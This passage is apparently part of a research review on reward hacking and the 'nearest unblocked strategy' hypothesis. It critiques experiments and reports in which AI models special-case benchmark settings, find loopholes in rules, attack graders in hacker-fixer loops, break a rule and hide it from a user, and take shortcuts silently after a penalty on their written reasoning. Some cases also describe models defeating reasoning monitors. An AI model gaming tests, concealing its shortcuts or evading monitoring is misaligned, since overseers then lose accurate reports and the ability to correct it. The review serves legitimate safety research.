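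Some special treatment of the measured settings was not visible in the code. On another task, Opus 4.7 doubled the speed on the measured settings by rewriting a shared routine. The unseen setting used that routine 15 times per thread, which overloaded the processor's fast memory and slowed the program to about a third of its original speed. That setting did not appear in the model's recorded reasoning. A distance measure based on the program's text would have missed this case.

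For three runs, Gallego later tested each successive best program on the unseen setting. The measured and unseen scores behaved similarly until a program with special treatment became the best. After that, the measured score kept rising, while the unseen score dropped below the starting program's or the program failed outright. These are strength curves with rounds on the horizontal axis, and the exploit appears in them suddenly. If exploits often appear this way, an average over many runs could look like gradual movement toward a boundary even though no single run moved gradually.

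The experiment doesn't quite establish Gallego's claim that selection pressure alone produced the special treatment. Gallego reasons that no one asked the models to cheat, but the models knew how the score worked and saw their speed on each measured setting, so they could aim at those settings even without selection. Opus 4.7 described its fast method as being for "the benchmark case". Running a loop that keeps revisions at random, or checking whether rejected programs contained special treatment as often as kept ones, would help separate the effect of selection from that of the models' knowledge of the scoring.

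The rates are also uncertain. Gallego used one chip and ran each combination of model and task once. When he repeated three runs, one reproduced a genuine gain, one produced a similar loss on the unseen setting through a different kind of special treatment, and one found no improvement. An AI auditor assigned the causes, and a second AI auditor, which didn't see the first one's grades, agreed on 15 of 21 cases. The two agreed on 18 of 21 when judging only whether the result was gamed or benign.

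Gallego also proves a bound that amounts to another measure of search strength, the amount of feedback that the solver receives. Let N be the number of measured settings, drawn at random, k the number of bits of feedback, and B the range of possible scores. With probability 1 − β, no candidate's measured score exceeds its true average by more than

B × √[((k + 1) log 2 + log(1/β)) / (2N)].

If each of ten rounds reveals only whether the new program is better, then k = 10. With three settings and β = 0.05, the bound is 1.33B, which is larger than the whole range, so it guarantees nothing. Reducing it to 0.1B would take about 530 settings. The actual loop reported detailed timings, which carry far more than one bit per round. The bound applies to any solver, so it describes how far a score could be inflated and does not predict how much a particular model will inflate it.

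### Hiding the test setting

The instructions for three of the cryptographic tasks mistakenly revealed the unseen setting. Several winning programs contained a branch written for that setting and passed the final test, so Gallego had counted them as successes. He then reran the three tasks with all three models, once with the original instructions and once with the setting removed from everything the model saw. The tests stayed the same.

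Four of the nine final programs had a dedicated branch for the setting when it was disclosed, and all four branches disappeared when it was hidden. One program written with the setting hidden did have a branch that covered it, but GPT-5.5 had evidently drawn on public knowledge, since the setting is a standard size for a cryptographic hash. The model had optimized every size it listed, and the gain transferred.

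Nine pairs of runs is a small sample, but the code is fairly direct evidence of the link, since its branches matched the disclosed values. The effect on performance is much less clear. Seven of nine programs passed the final test with the setting disclosed, and eight of nine passed with it hidden. On one task, GPT-5.5's speed on the unseen setting fell from 2.31 to 0.68 times the starting program's when Gallego hid the setting. He interprets the drop as exposing a weakness that the leak had concealed. But two other models did better on the same task with the setting hidden. Opus 4.7 went from a wrong answer to 2.29, and Gemini went from 0.54 to 2.17. With one run per condition, differences of this size could be due to chance.

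The experiment supports the idea that solutions follow what is checked, but the models also wrote branches for the disclosed setting, which the loop never measured. Selection couldn't have rewarded those branches. The models wrote them because they had read about the test. For a solver that can read, search strength therefore includes the information it has about the rules, and an experimenter who varies only the number of samples or steps doesn't control for that information.

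A next step would be to tell copies of the same model different settings and check whether their branches change to match, much as Japanese carmakers followed the weight thresholds. The values should come from a range too large to guess. Gallego proves that a program limited to recognizing particular values gains almost nothing when no one value is likely to come up. Similarly, the two size tests caught GPT-5.5's special treatment of powers of two by using 192 and 1,536.

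## Adding prohibitions one after another

The rule against hard-coding in Gallego's experiment applied from the first round. In Arbital's heroin story, the programmers instead add each rule after seeing what the AI prefers. An experimenter can do the same, adding one prohibition at a time and keeping the rest of the search fixed.

### The design and its controls

The solver first searches without any new rules, and the experimenter records its best solution. The experimenter then forbids that solution and all others in the same class, and the solver searches again with the same budget. They repeat this until the solver finds no good solution. In each round, the experimenter records the new solution's score, its distance from the forbidden solutions, and whether it works by the same mechanism as they do.

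Suppose a solution is a number x from 0 to 10, and the solver always finds the best one allowed. The score is the larger of 100 − (x − 8)² and 97 − (x − 2)², so it has a peak at 8 and a slightly lower one at 2. Each prohibition excludes every x less than 1 unit away from the latest solution.

| Prohibitions in force | Best allowed x | Score | Distance from the previous solution | Distance to the nearest forbidden solution |
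|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 100 | – | – |
| 1 | 9 (tied with 7) | 99 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 99 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 97 | 5 | 5 |

Under the first two prohibitions, the solver stays at the edge of the forbidden region, which fits the alignment prediction. Its second move is 2 units long only because it switched to the other side of the region, so the distance to the nearest forbidden solution is a better measure than the length of the move. Under three prohibitions, the best remaining solution near the first peak scores only 96, and the solver moves to the second peak. It would have moved there immediately if the prohibitions had been twice as wide.

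The number of short moves therefore depends on how broadly the experimenter defines each class. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a post about the alignment argument, gives the example of a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. When its owners forbid breaking white vases, it breaks a blue one, then a red one. An experimenter who bans one color at a time can get a sequence as long as the list of colors. The experimenter should fix the width of the prohibitions in advance and then repeat the test with a different width, as with the width of the band for boundary mass.

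The design also needs a run with no new prohibitions, because a solver that keeps training will change anyway. A third run should add prohibitions of the same length that forbid things the solver never does, because any extra text can change what a language model writes. Suppose solutions move by 5 units on average after a relevant rule, 3 after an irrelevant one and 2 after none. If these effects simply add up, continued training accounts for 2 of the 5 units, the presence of a new rule for 1, and the rule's content for only 2.

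Each prohibition also has to work as intended. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) recommends running every repaired test on the exploit it should block and on a known correct solution, instead of relying on a judge's opinion that the repair works. Without these checks, an exploit that survived a faulty rule could be mistaken for a new one, and a rule that blocks everything would look like a success.

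Finally, the experimenter has to choose whether to retrain the same solver in each round or start a new one. A retrained solver may stay near an old solution because it starts from its previous state. A new solver does not start there, so if it also ends up near the forbidden solution, the score is a more likely reason.

### Forbidding one hockey shot at a time

In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) used a similar design at Electronic Arts to find weaknesses in the computer-controlled goalkeeper of an ice hockey video game. They trained a reinforcement learning agent to score until it stopped improving, then recorded the average position and most common type of its shots over 100 goals. From then on, shots of that type from within 2 meters of that position earned no reward. The researchers then trained a new agent from scratch.

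The team also ran the search 20 times without any prohibition. Nine agents settled on a snapshot from the left of the goal and 11 on a backhand from the right. With prohibitions, two separate sequences of ten rounds each found both of these strategies and eight more, so the prohibitions clearly changed what the agents did beyond the ordinary variation between runs. When the team first used the method, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had found in the same version of the game.

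It is less clear whether the agents moved to the nearest unblocked shot. The rule keeps shots of the same type at least 2 meters apart on average, so the test would be whether new positions lie just beyond 2 meters more often than chance predicts. Fuchs and colleagues plotted the positions but didn't make that comparison. In one sequence, the second and eighth agents shot from almost the same place with different types of shot, which the rule allowed. Two later agents also shared a position, but their routes were far apart because they skated toward it from opposite sides.

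One sequence continued for 30 rounds, with one agent per round. A strategy joined the forbidden list if it scored on more than 10 percent of attempts. The first ten agents all passed this cutoff, but 11 of the next 20 fell short, so good strategies became scarcer. They had not run out after the three straight failures in rounds 27 to 29, because round 30 succeeded under the same prohibitions. Failed strategies never joined the list, so the agents in these four rounds differed only in their random starting points.

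The other sequence, which stopped after ten rounds, shows how easily a prohibition can fail to cover the strategy it is meant to ban. One agent alternated between two positions depending on where it started, and about a third of its shots fell outside the 2-meter zone drawn around the average. The next agent could have copied those shots and still earned the reward. In an early version, agents scored without shooting, and the software did not record these goals as strategies. Some of the apparent persistence in such an experiment can therefore result from how the experimenter describes the old solution.

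### Turning loopholes into new rules

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar cycle to written regulations. Its benchmark, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated rule systems. For the 32 historical systems, the researchers took real regulations and removed the amendments that later closed their loopholes. The 20 synthetic systems have loopholes that the researchers planted, and the 20 fictional systems are versions of the synthetic ones set in places such as a magical academy.

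In each system, a language model reads the regulation, the scoring criteria and any added rules, then writes a plan. In the airline system, for example, it plays a traveler who earns points for reaching a destination cheaply. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, translates the plan into actions from a fixed list, works out their consequences and calculates a score. The first model never sees the list of actions or the formulas that determine the consequences, and nobody tells it to look for loopholes.

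The main solver was Qwen3-30B-A3B, trained by reinforcement learning for ten iterations of six plans each. A plan that broke an added rule received zero points. Any other plan received 0.5 points, or 1 point if it beat the best score so far, plus up to 1 more point for its rank among the six. After each iteration, Gemini wrote a rule against each successful exploit, and the rule was added to the prompt for the next iteration.

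Liu and colleagues measured recall, the share of the withheld amendments that match at least one discovered strategy. They compared reinforcement learning with three methods that left the solver's parameters unchanged, each with the same limit of 60 plans. One-pass sampling generated all its plans at once, without any added rules. The frozen model generated its plans in stages and was given the growing list of rules. Evolutionary search combined and altered the better plans.

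| Method | Historical, first strategy only | Historical, all strategies | Synthetic, all strategies | Fictional, all strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 44.37% | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| One-pass sampling | 33.75% | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Frozen model with growing rules | 31.87% | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search | 43.44% | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |

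On the historical set, reinforcement learning had the highest recall and precision. About 91 percent of its strategies matched a real amendment, compared with 84 percent for one-pass sampling. Four other models trained the same way recovered between 46 and 52 percent of the amendments. A model can therefore find real loopholes by optimizing a score, without instructions to look for them.

It gives much weaker evidence that the added rules drove the search. Reinforcement learning already led one-pass sampling by 10.6 percentage points when runs discovered their first strategy, before any exploit had become a rule, so the added rules could not have produced that lead. By the end of the runs, the lead was 7.5 points.

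Comparing the two methods that used the untrained model makes the effect of the rules easier to isolate. With the growing rules, recall was 11 points lower than with one-pass sampling on the historical set and 10 points lower on the fictional set, but 2 points higher on the synthetic set. The rules may have excluded broad plans that would have matched several amendments, or the longer prompt may have distracted the model. A test with irrelevant rules of equal length would help separate these possibilities.

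Liu and colleagues conclude that adding rules isn't enough without training, and that updating the model's parameters keeps the search moving to new weaknesses. The trained and frozen models both saw growing rules. The gap between them was 18 points on the historical set, which supports the claim about training, but only 1 point on the fictional set. None of the four methods trained the model without adding rules, so we can't tell how much of the benefit required the prohibitions.

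One-pass sampling also beat reinforcement learning by 8.5 points on the fictional set. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the planted loopholes, which leave little to discover once a solver has found the main one. This explanation is plausible and matches Arbital's condition that the domain must be rich. A model trained on the historical systems also scored over 15 points higher on both planted sets than models trained on those sets directly. This comparison used the best of several checkpoints (saved stages of training), which makes the advantage look larger.

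### Discovery is not distance

Recall would be a poor measure of boundary-seeking even if reinforcement learning had won every comparison. In the airline system, one plan matched nine of the ten withheld amendments because it used many tactics at once, including tickets with unused legs, carry-on luggage and comparisons of fuel surcharges. A run could reach 90 percent recall with that plan alone, without ever moving to another plan. A run that made ten small moves around one weakness might match only one amendment.

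The order in which the model found exploits is also slightly informative. In the system based on US drug patents, the first rule prompted by the model's exploits corresponded to a 2003 reform, and the next ones to a 2013 court decision. Later rules resembled bills that Congress had not passed by 2026. Liu and colleagues present this as a tendency in one system and don't expect it to hold generally. The model's original training data may also have described the reforms in their historical order.

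Another test multiplied every penalty in the scoring criteria by a factor between 0 and 20. In a social media system, for instance, the penalty for a suspended account rose from 100 points to 2,000 at a factor of 20. Larger penalties delayed the first successful loophole, but recall stayed roughly constant, and the model still recovered most historical loopholes at the highest setting.

This is useful evidence against relying on larger penalties. However, the multiplier only changes the penalty for bad outcomes that the criteria already list, and a plan that avoids those outcomes incurs no penalty however large the multiplier is. Recall was also about the same when the multiplier was zero, which removed the penalties entirely. The penalties therefore didn't determine which loopholes the model found, and the test can't show whether its plans stayed close to a penalized outcome.

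Limiting the search had a somewhat larger effect. On three historical systems, average recall fell from 0.70 to 0.57 when the model sampled less randomly, and rose to 0.80 when it sampled more randomly. Penalizing departures from the starting model left recall between 0.67 and 0.73. These results suggest that the variety of plans matters for discovery, but again they don't show where the plans fall relative to a rule.

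Liu and colleagues also measured how long strategies survive under shared rules. They pooled the strategies from different methods and, in each of five rounds, added a rule against the most common loophole among the survivors. A judge then decided which strategies still worked. Strategies from reinforcement learning survived much longer than those from evolutionary search, although closing them individually took a similar number of separate rules for both kinds.

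No solver searched again after rules were added, so this test measures how well existing plans withstand new rules. The result also depends on which rules are chosen, because one rule can eliminate all of a method's plans that are versions of the most common loophole. If plans from reinforcement learning survive longer, it could be because the method finds deeper weaknesses, or because its plans were less concentrated on the loopholes that the rules closed first.

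### What happened after 100 iterations

Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 to 100 iterations on five historical systems. These runs are the closest thing in SocioHack to a long sequence of prohibitions.

| System | Distinct loopholes found | Rules added | Iteration with the best score | Pass rate in the last iteration | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% | 80% |
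| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% | 70% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% | 30% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% | 70% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% | 80% |

The model kept finding loopholes through all 100 iterations, which Liu and colleagues describe as persistent co-evolution between exploits and rules. But four of the five runs ended with a pass rate of zero, so the rules may eventually have left the model with few successful plans. Training for so long on a single system may also have damaged the model's ability to write good plans. A run of the same length without added rules would help distinguish these two explanations. The zero pass rates are also imprecise, because with six plans per iteration, the true rate could be as high as 46 percent.

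A change in the model's plans between rounds could reflect a better search instead of a response to the latest rule. A new prohibition can only remove solutions, so it can't raise the best score available. In the airline and credit card systems, the best score came in the first two iterations, and the rules may have lowered it afterward. In the purchasing system, the best score came at iteration 50, after the run had added many rules, so the model had evidently not found the best allowed plan earlier.

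Liu and colleagues report that many of the generated rules blocked the visible terms that earned reward but not the underlying mechanism. Later plans in the drug patent and credit card systems kept the same exploit structure and changed their wording to fit the rules. This persistence is the study's best evidence for a nearest unblocked strategy. It also fits a leak, because a rule that never covered the mechanism did not require the model to abandon it.

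Many of these later plans also scored poorly. If the model was staying near the old exploit because the score rose in that direction, its plans should have scored well compared with the alternatives. Their resemblance to the exploit could instead be left over from earlier training. Deciding between these explanations would require comparing the plans' scores with those of allowed plans that use a different mechanism.

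All the recall figures depend on Gemini's classification of whether a strategy and an amendment concern the same loophole. Two people labeled 100 pairs, half of which Gemini had classified as matches, and a third settled their disagreements. The two people agreed on 83 pairs, and Gemini agreed with the final label on 93. Because Gemini's classifications were evenly split, chance would give about 50 percent agreement. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore (0.93 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.86.

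That is high, and it suggests that a similar judge could tell whether two successive exploits share a mechanism, except perhaps when one is a small variation on a forbidden plan. Gemini also scored the plans and wrote the new rules, so a separate judge would be safer. In a check of Gemini's scoring, human labelers accepted its translation of plans into actions in 90 percent of judgments.

### Do the exploits run out?

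Developers who want graders that AI systems can't cheat have a reason to run many rounds of prohibition. In a hacker-fixer loop, one language model tries to earn full marks without doing the task, another repairs the grader, and the first then attacks the repaired version. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) ran such a loop for up to 15 rounds on several collections of computing tasks.

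At several stages, a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, attacked the graders of 102 command-line tasks, making three attempts at each task. It could see the grader's code in only one of the two conditions.

| Stage | Successful attacks, code hidden | Successful attacks, code visible | Honest attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original grader | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Grader isolated, before any repairs | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
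| After 2 rounds | 18.3% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 13.1% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| After 10 rounds | 12.7% | 67.0% | 91.5% |
| After 15 rounds | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

Exploits became rarer over 15 rounds of repair but didn't disappear. When Opus 5 could read the code, it still succeeded in most attempts. When the code was hidden, restructuring the task so that the grader ran in a separate environment the solver couldn't alter lowered the success rate more than the 15 rounds that followed. The rate barely changed after the fifth round.

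The repairs passed several checks, including one that known honest solutions still earned full marks. When Zeng and colleagues removed these checks, the success rate of attacks with visible code fell to 57.5 percent, but the share of honest attempts that passed also fell, to 71.2 percent. Counting only blocked exploits would have made the graders repaired without these checks look better, even though they rejected more honest attempts.

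The researchers also compared the loop with a single repair. They collected up to 15 successful attacks on the isolated grader and repaired it once, using the same kinds of checks. Attacks with visible code then succeeded 83.3 percent of the time, versus 63.1 percent after the full loop. Searching again after each repair evidently revealed weaknesses that the first batch of attacks hadn't. But those weaknesses may have been there from the start, and the attacker may have just used easier ones first.

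In one software task, the first attacks on the repaired grader interfered with the routine that compared answers, and the next ones interfered with its replacement. Later attacks made up answers or skipped tests. The early moves look like short steps from one exploit to the next, and the later ones are harder to classify. Zeng and colleagues didn't measure the distance between successive exploits, so we can't tell from their success rates how common either kind of move is.

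The loop could miss exploits because it normally stopped work on a task after three failed attacks in a row. If an exploit succeeds in 10 percent of attempts, three independent attempts will all fail 73 percent of the time. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier version of the loop in which, on one task, 49 attempts without access to the grader's code failed to find a type of exploit that attackers with access found twice.

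That version ran for up to ten rounds. A stronger attacker's success rate fell from 76 percent to zero on KernelBench, a set of tasks about writing fast programs for graphics processors, but only from 39 to 17 percent on the command-line tasks. The KernelBench tasks share a common grader, so a repair for one could protect the others. Whether exploits run out therefore depends on how varied the graders are, as well as on the number of rounds.

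*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) also found large differences between benchmarks. After one round of repairs, the original exploits almost never worked, but a new search often found others. The repairs cut the new search's success rate by more than half on only four benchmarks. Two of those four had no remaining exploits that the search could find within three rounds. The researchers attribute the difference to how secure each benchmark's original design was.

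Even when exploits recur, they may become less valuable. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, the adversary usually found a new exploit after the first repair. But over successive rewrites of a grading rubric, the average margin by which a new exploit outscored an honest answer fell from 0.43 to 0.01. Recording only whether an exploit existed would have missed nearly all of this improvement, which is one reason to record the score in every round.

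The attackers in all these loops were told to find exploits, whereas the original prediction was about an AI that finds them by pursuing its ordinary goal, as in the heroin story. The loops can show which exploits remain available to a determined attacker, but not how often a solver would choose them if it were only trying to raise its score.

### Eurisko's fleets and evolved organisms

Stories of systems that got around successive prohibitions are much older than these experiments. A comment under *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* cites Eurisko as a real example of the problem. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote the program to discover new concepts and rules of thumb. In 1981, he used it to design a fleet for a tournament of Traveller, a war game with hundreds of pages of rules and an imaginary budget of a trillion credits.

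Most players entered about 20 large ships with huge guns. Eurisko won with 96 ships, close to the legal maximum of 100. Most were slow and heavily armored with many small weapons, and agility was slightly above the minimum. Lenat explains in *Nature of Heuristics III* that one of the program's rules of thumb was to choose nearly extreme designs. A test that counted only active constraints might have missed these designs, because they were close to several limits without reaching them.

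Eurisko also exploited a threshold in the damage rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 people to 100. The program designed ships that needed 99 people and gave each a crew of 101. The first hit left 100, still enough to operate the ship.

The organizers changed the rules for 1982 to eliminate such designs. They prohibited repairs to damaged ships, which made a tiny, almost unhittable ship much less useful. They also stopped damaged warships from instantly trading places with fuel ships in the rear. In a companion paper, Lenat writes that the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. One new loophole was that a damaged ship could sink itself to avoid slowing down the rest of the fleet.

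Eurisko won again with a fleet made up mostly of very fast, unarmored ships. This fleet was very different from the old one in speed and armor, but less different in how it won, since both relied on odd interactions between rules. The case fits the idea that a capable search will find another loophole, but it gives less support to the idea that the next solution will be the one most similar to the last.

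This case also lacks nearly every feature of the sequential design. The organizers changed many rules at once, including some that made large weapons cheaper, and nobody ran the search again under the old rules for comparison. Lenat reviewed the program's results about every 12 hours of machine time, removing ideas he thought were bad and rewarding those he liked. He credited himself with 60 percent of the 1981 win and Eurisko with 40 percent. There was no third round. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that the organizers threatened to end the tournament if Lenat entered and won again.

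*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, contains a case with a clearer sequence. Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated self-copying organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system tested each mutant separately and eliminated it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed constant for a while and then rose again. The organisms had evolved to recognize the test's inputs and stop copying when they appeared.

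Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. Some tasks sped up the organisms' copying, and the organisms began to perform these tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could copy itself faster in the normal environment. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

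Both evasions worked because organisms could behave differently in the test than they did afterward. The third rule removed this weakness by measuring copying in the normal environment. The sequence is close to the pattern Arbital describes, and it also shows that such a sequence can end when a rule addresses the mechanism behind the evasions. But the account includes no copying rates, number of repeated runs, or comparison without the new rules. It is also unclear whether the second evasion evolved after the second rule or was already present in a few organisms.

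Collections of such stories can't show how common the pattern is, because researchers contribute cases that surprised them. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contains 26 newer anecdotes from across machine learning, 16 of them previously unpublished. Its firsthand accounts and checked details improve the historical record, but the sample still consists of surprises, so it includes few cases in which a researcher added a rule and the system went back to doing its task.

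## How language models respond to a single new rule, penalty or barrier

When a model is trained under a long sequence of prohibitions, the effect of each new rule is hard to separate from the effects of continued training. A single intervention is easier to interpret, provided someone recorded the model's earlier behavior. Developers can intervene with a written instruction, a penalty in training or a technical block, and each sets a different boundary. What an instruction forbids depends on how the model interprets it, and the model can ignore it. A penalty applies to whatever the grader detects, and the model can keep doing the forbidden thing and receive a lower reward. A technical block, such as deleting a file that contains the answers, makes some solutions impossible, so they disappear even if nothing else about the model changes.

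After any of these interventions, an agent that used to look up an answer might look it up somewhere else, solve the task honestly or give up. Only the first outcome fits the alignment prediction.

### Learning what a rule is for

The prediction assumes a solver works around a prohibition as written. Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, suggested an alternative in the post about the cleaning robot that breaks vases of one color after another. The owners could have the robot treat each patch as an example and learn the general behavior the patches are meant to prevent. A robot that learned this well would stop breaking vases altogether, even in colors nobody had mentioned.

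Armstrong pointed out that even the first patch requires some learning, because the robot has to recognize a white vase in any place and light. He hoped that an AI might eventually infer restrictions very different from its examples, such as a rule against imprisoning small children. He left open whether any set of examples would be enough and whether the system would instead learn to manipulate the people supplying them.

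A commenter under the post argued that learning may favor the broader rule, because a concept with loopholes is more complex than one without. A reply pointed out that this helps only when the unwanted rule is more complex. For example, if people reward an AI by pressing a button, the simplest explanation of its rewards is often that they come from the button.

A rule that names only some of the routes to an exploit can test Armstrong's idea. Suppose that in 100 attempts, a coding agent takes the answer from a project's version history 40 times and from a cached copy of the finished code 10 times, and solves the task honestly 50 times. A new instruction forbids using the history but doesn't mention the cache.

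| Response to the instruction | History | Cache | Honest solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction yet | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Drops the history and keeps its other habits in proportion | 0 | 17 | 83 |
| Switches to the nearest substitute | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Learns the purpose of the rule | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The clearest sign that the agent has learned the instruction's purpose is that use of the cache falls below 10, although no one forbade it. If the instruction listed both routes, the agent could just be following it literally.

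*Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes two experiments that give some evidence of how far models extend what they learn, though the training rewarded bad behavior instead of forbidding it. Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began giving dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. It cheated on graded tasks, but it was worse than the regular model at refusing harmful requests only when a prompt said it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. A model can therefore apply a lesson far beyond its training examples, or only where a feature shared by those examples is present. If prohibitions generalize in the second way, a model that learned not to cheat on coding tests might not apply the lesson elsewhere.

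### Instructions that name the forbidden route

Auditors have compared how an instruction and a technical block affect coding agents. According to *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026), which summarizes their findings, several open models attempted shortcuts in most of their runs. Cutting off network access did not remove the behavior, but prompts that named the forbidden channels reduced it. To test Armstrong's idea, the auditors would also need to know how the models used channels that the prompt did not name.

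Models can also obey an instruction literally, as Opus 4.7 did with the ban on hard-coding in Gallego's experiment, or disobey it. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent, built from an official tutorial, that received an unexpected response from one of its tools. In its reasoning, the model recognized that a rule applied and that it could comply by refusing, but it broke the rule and concealed this from the user. A single case can't show how often this happens.

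When a rule is a list of permitted changes, an experimenter can measure how far outside it the violations fall. Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026), in *Incident-Arena*, had AI agents repair faults in running business software, and checked whether each agent had changed only the permitted settings. In 448 failed repairs, the agent had changed something else. The researchers could locate the change in 439 of these:

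| What the agent changed | Cases |
|---|---|
| A setting in a different subsystem from the fault | 261 |
| A neighboring setting in the right subsystem | 70 |
| The right setting, but past its limit | 57 |
| A protected database setting | 51 |

Of the violations, 29 percent involved the right setting or one next to it. There is no baseline for this figure, which seems low for agents that were supposedly staying close to a boundary. If most of the software's settings were in other subsystems, agents changing settings at random would have landed even further away. The agents also couldn't see the checks, so many of these changes were probably mistakes. In 38 cases, for example, an agent set the number of database connections correctly and then raised it past the maximum.

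ImpossibleBench, which Thaman (2026) describes in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, is a set of coding tasks with tests that no honest solution can pass. Every pass is therefore an exploit, which makes it easy to measure the effect of an anti-cheating instruction. But a model that stops cheating can only fail, so the results don't show whether it tried to solve the task honestly or gave up.

A small early study of an unwinnable game shows that changing a prompt's wording can change what a model chooses to do. Malmqvist (2025), in *Winning at All Cost*, described a losing tic-tac-toe position to three models and asked whether they would make a move, edit the game's files or exit. When the prompt gave the aim as winning, two models always chose a legal move and the third, o3-mini, did so 94 percent of the time. A different prompt described the player as one who never even considers a move that would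 lead to losing. All three legal moves lose, so this rule in effect forbade them all. The models then chose to exit in 51 to 66 percent of answers, which they had never done under the first prompt.

Under the first prompt, o3-mini always chose either to make a legal move or to edit a file. Under the new prompt it never chose to edit a file, so earlier behavior doesn't explain the change. But the new prompt also didn't say that the aim was to win, so the models may have exited because they had a different goal.

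The number of runs needed to test whether an instruction reduces cheating depends heavily on how often the model cheats without it. Gray Swan, an AI security company, measured how often current models cheat across 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives a rate of 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. If an instruction halved the Gemini model's rate, an experimenter would need about 36 runs with the instruction and 36 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the 5 percent significance level. Detecting a halving for Astra would take about 5,800 of each.

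### Penalties in training

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google used a penalty for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied it to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

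To tell whether the model took fewer shortcuts overall, we need to know what the second pair of figures is a share of. Suppose it is a share of all shortcuts, and the model took 1,000 before the penalty, 888 discussed and 112 silent. A 61 percent fall leaves 346 discussed shortcuts. If silent ones make up 36.4 percent of the new total, there are about 198 of them. The total would have fallen to 544, but the model would have taken 86 more silent shortcuts than before. If the penalty had only removed discussed shortcuts, the 112 silent ones would have made up 24 percent of the remainder.

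If the figures are instead shares of all attempts, silent shortcuts rose by 25 percentage points. The total would then have fallen only if the model had openly discussed shortcuts in more than 41 percent of attempts before the penalty.

On either reading, the result is close to a nearest unblocked strategy. Google meant to discourage a shortcut, but the penalty depended on what the model wrote, so the model could avoid it by taking the shortcut without mentioning it. A comparison run without the penalty would show how much of the increase in silent shortcuts would have happened anyway.

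Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also found that training can change how often a model discloses an exploit. They trained models with reinforcement learning on questions where a cue, such as a professor's supposed opinion, pointed to a wrong answer that earned a high reward. After this training, 88 percent of one model's responses exploited the cue without saying so. The figure was 6 percent for a model they had first taught to acknowledge such cues. They attribute the difference to disclosure, since the second model came to mention the cue's influence up to 94 percent of the time.

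A researcher who counts exploits by reading a model's reasoning could therefore mistake a change in disclosure for a change in behavior. The market simulation had the same problem, since the regulator's scores changed more than the firms' conduct did. According to *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of Google's safety documents for that model, the model's reasoning is readable by default, but it can often defeat monitoring of that reasoning when motivated to, though it then performs somewhat worse on hard tasks. Records of what a model did, such as the files it opened, are a safer basis for measuring distance to a rule.

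A penalty can also target the right behavior but be too weak. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Maco-RL*, trained a model on office tasks involving email, calendars and documents, graded partly by a language model. The trained model began to send malformed requests to its software tools, and the grader tolerated them. One attempt earned full marks although the software had rejected its requests 90 times. Two training steps later, all 256 attempts contained rejected requests.

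The researchers restarted training from an earlier checkpoint three times, adding a further safeguard each time:

| Change | Steps from restart to the next failure |
|---|---|
| A fine of 0.1 points per format error, with a minimum score of zero | 76 |
| Shorter attempts as well | 57 |
| Zero reward and an immediate end to the attempt at the first malformed request | None in 100 steps |

The first penalty had no effect beyond ten errors, because the maximum reward was 1 and ten errors already removed all of it. The final rule closed this gap, but the evidence that it solved the problem is limited, because each version ran only once and 100 steps is not much longer than 76. Malformed requests don't earn points by themselves, so they may have been a breakdown that the grader failed to discourage rather than a search for a loophole.

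### When a barrier holds

Thaman's benchmark provides the best evidence that a prohibition can work without causing models to switch to another exploit. It gives agents multi-step tasks, such as analyzing server logs or training a small prediction model. The tasks can be solved honestly, but they also offer shortcuts that are common in real evaluations, such as grading scripts that the agent can read. The grader recomputes the answers on hidden data, and a separate set of rules searches each run's log for exploits.

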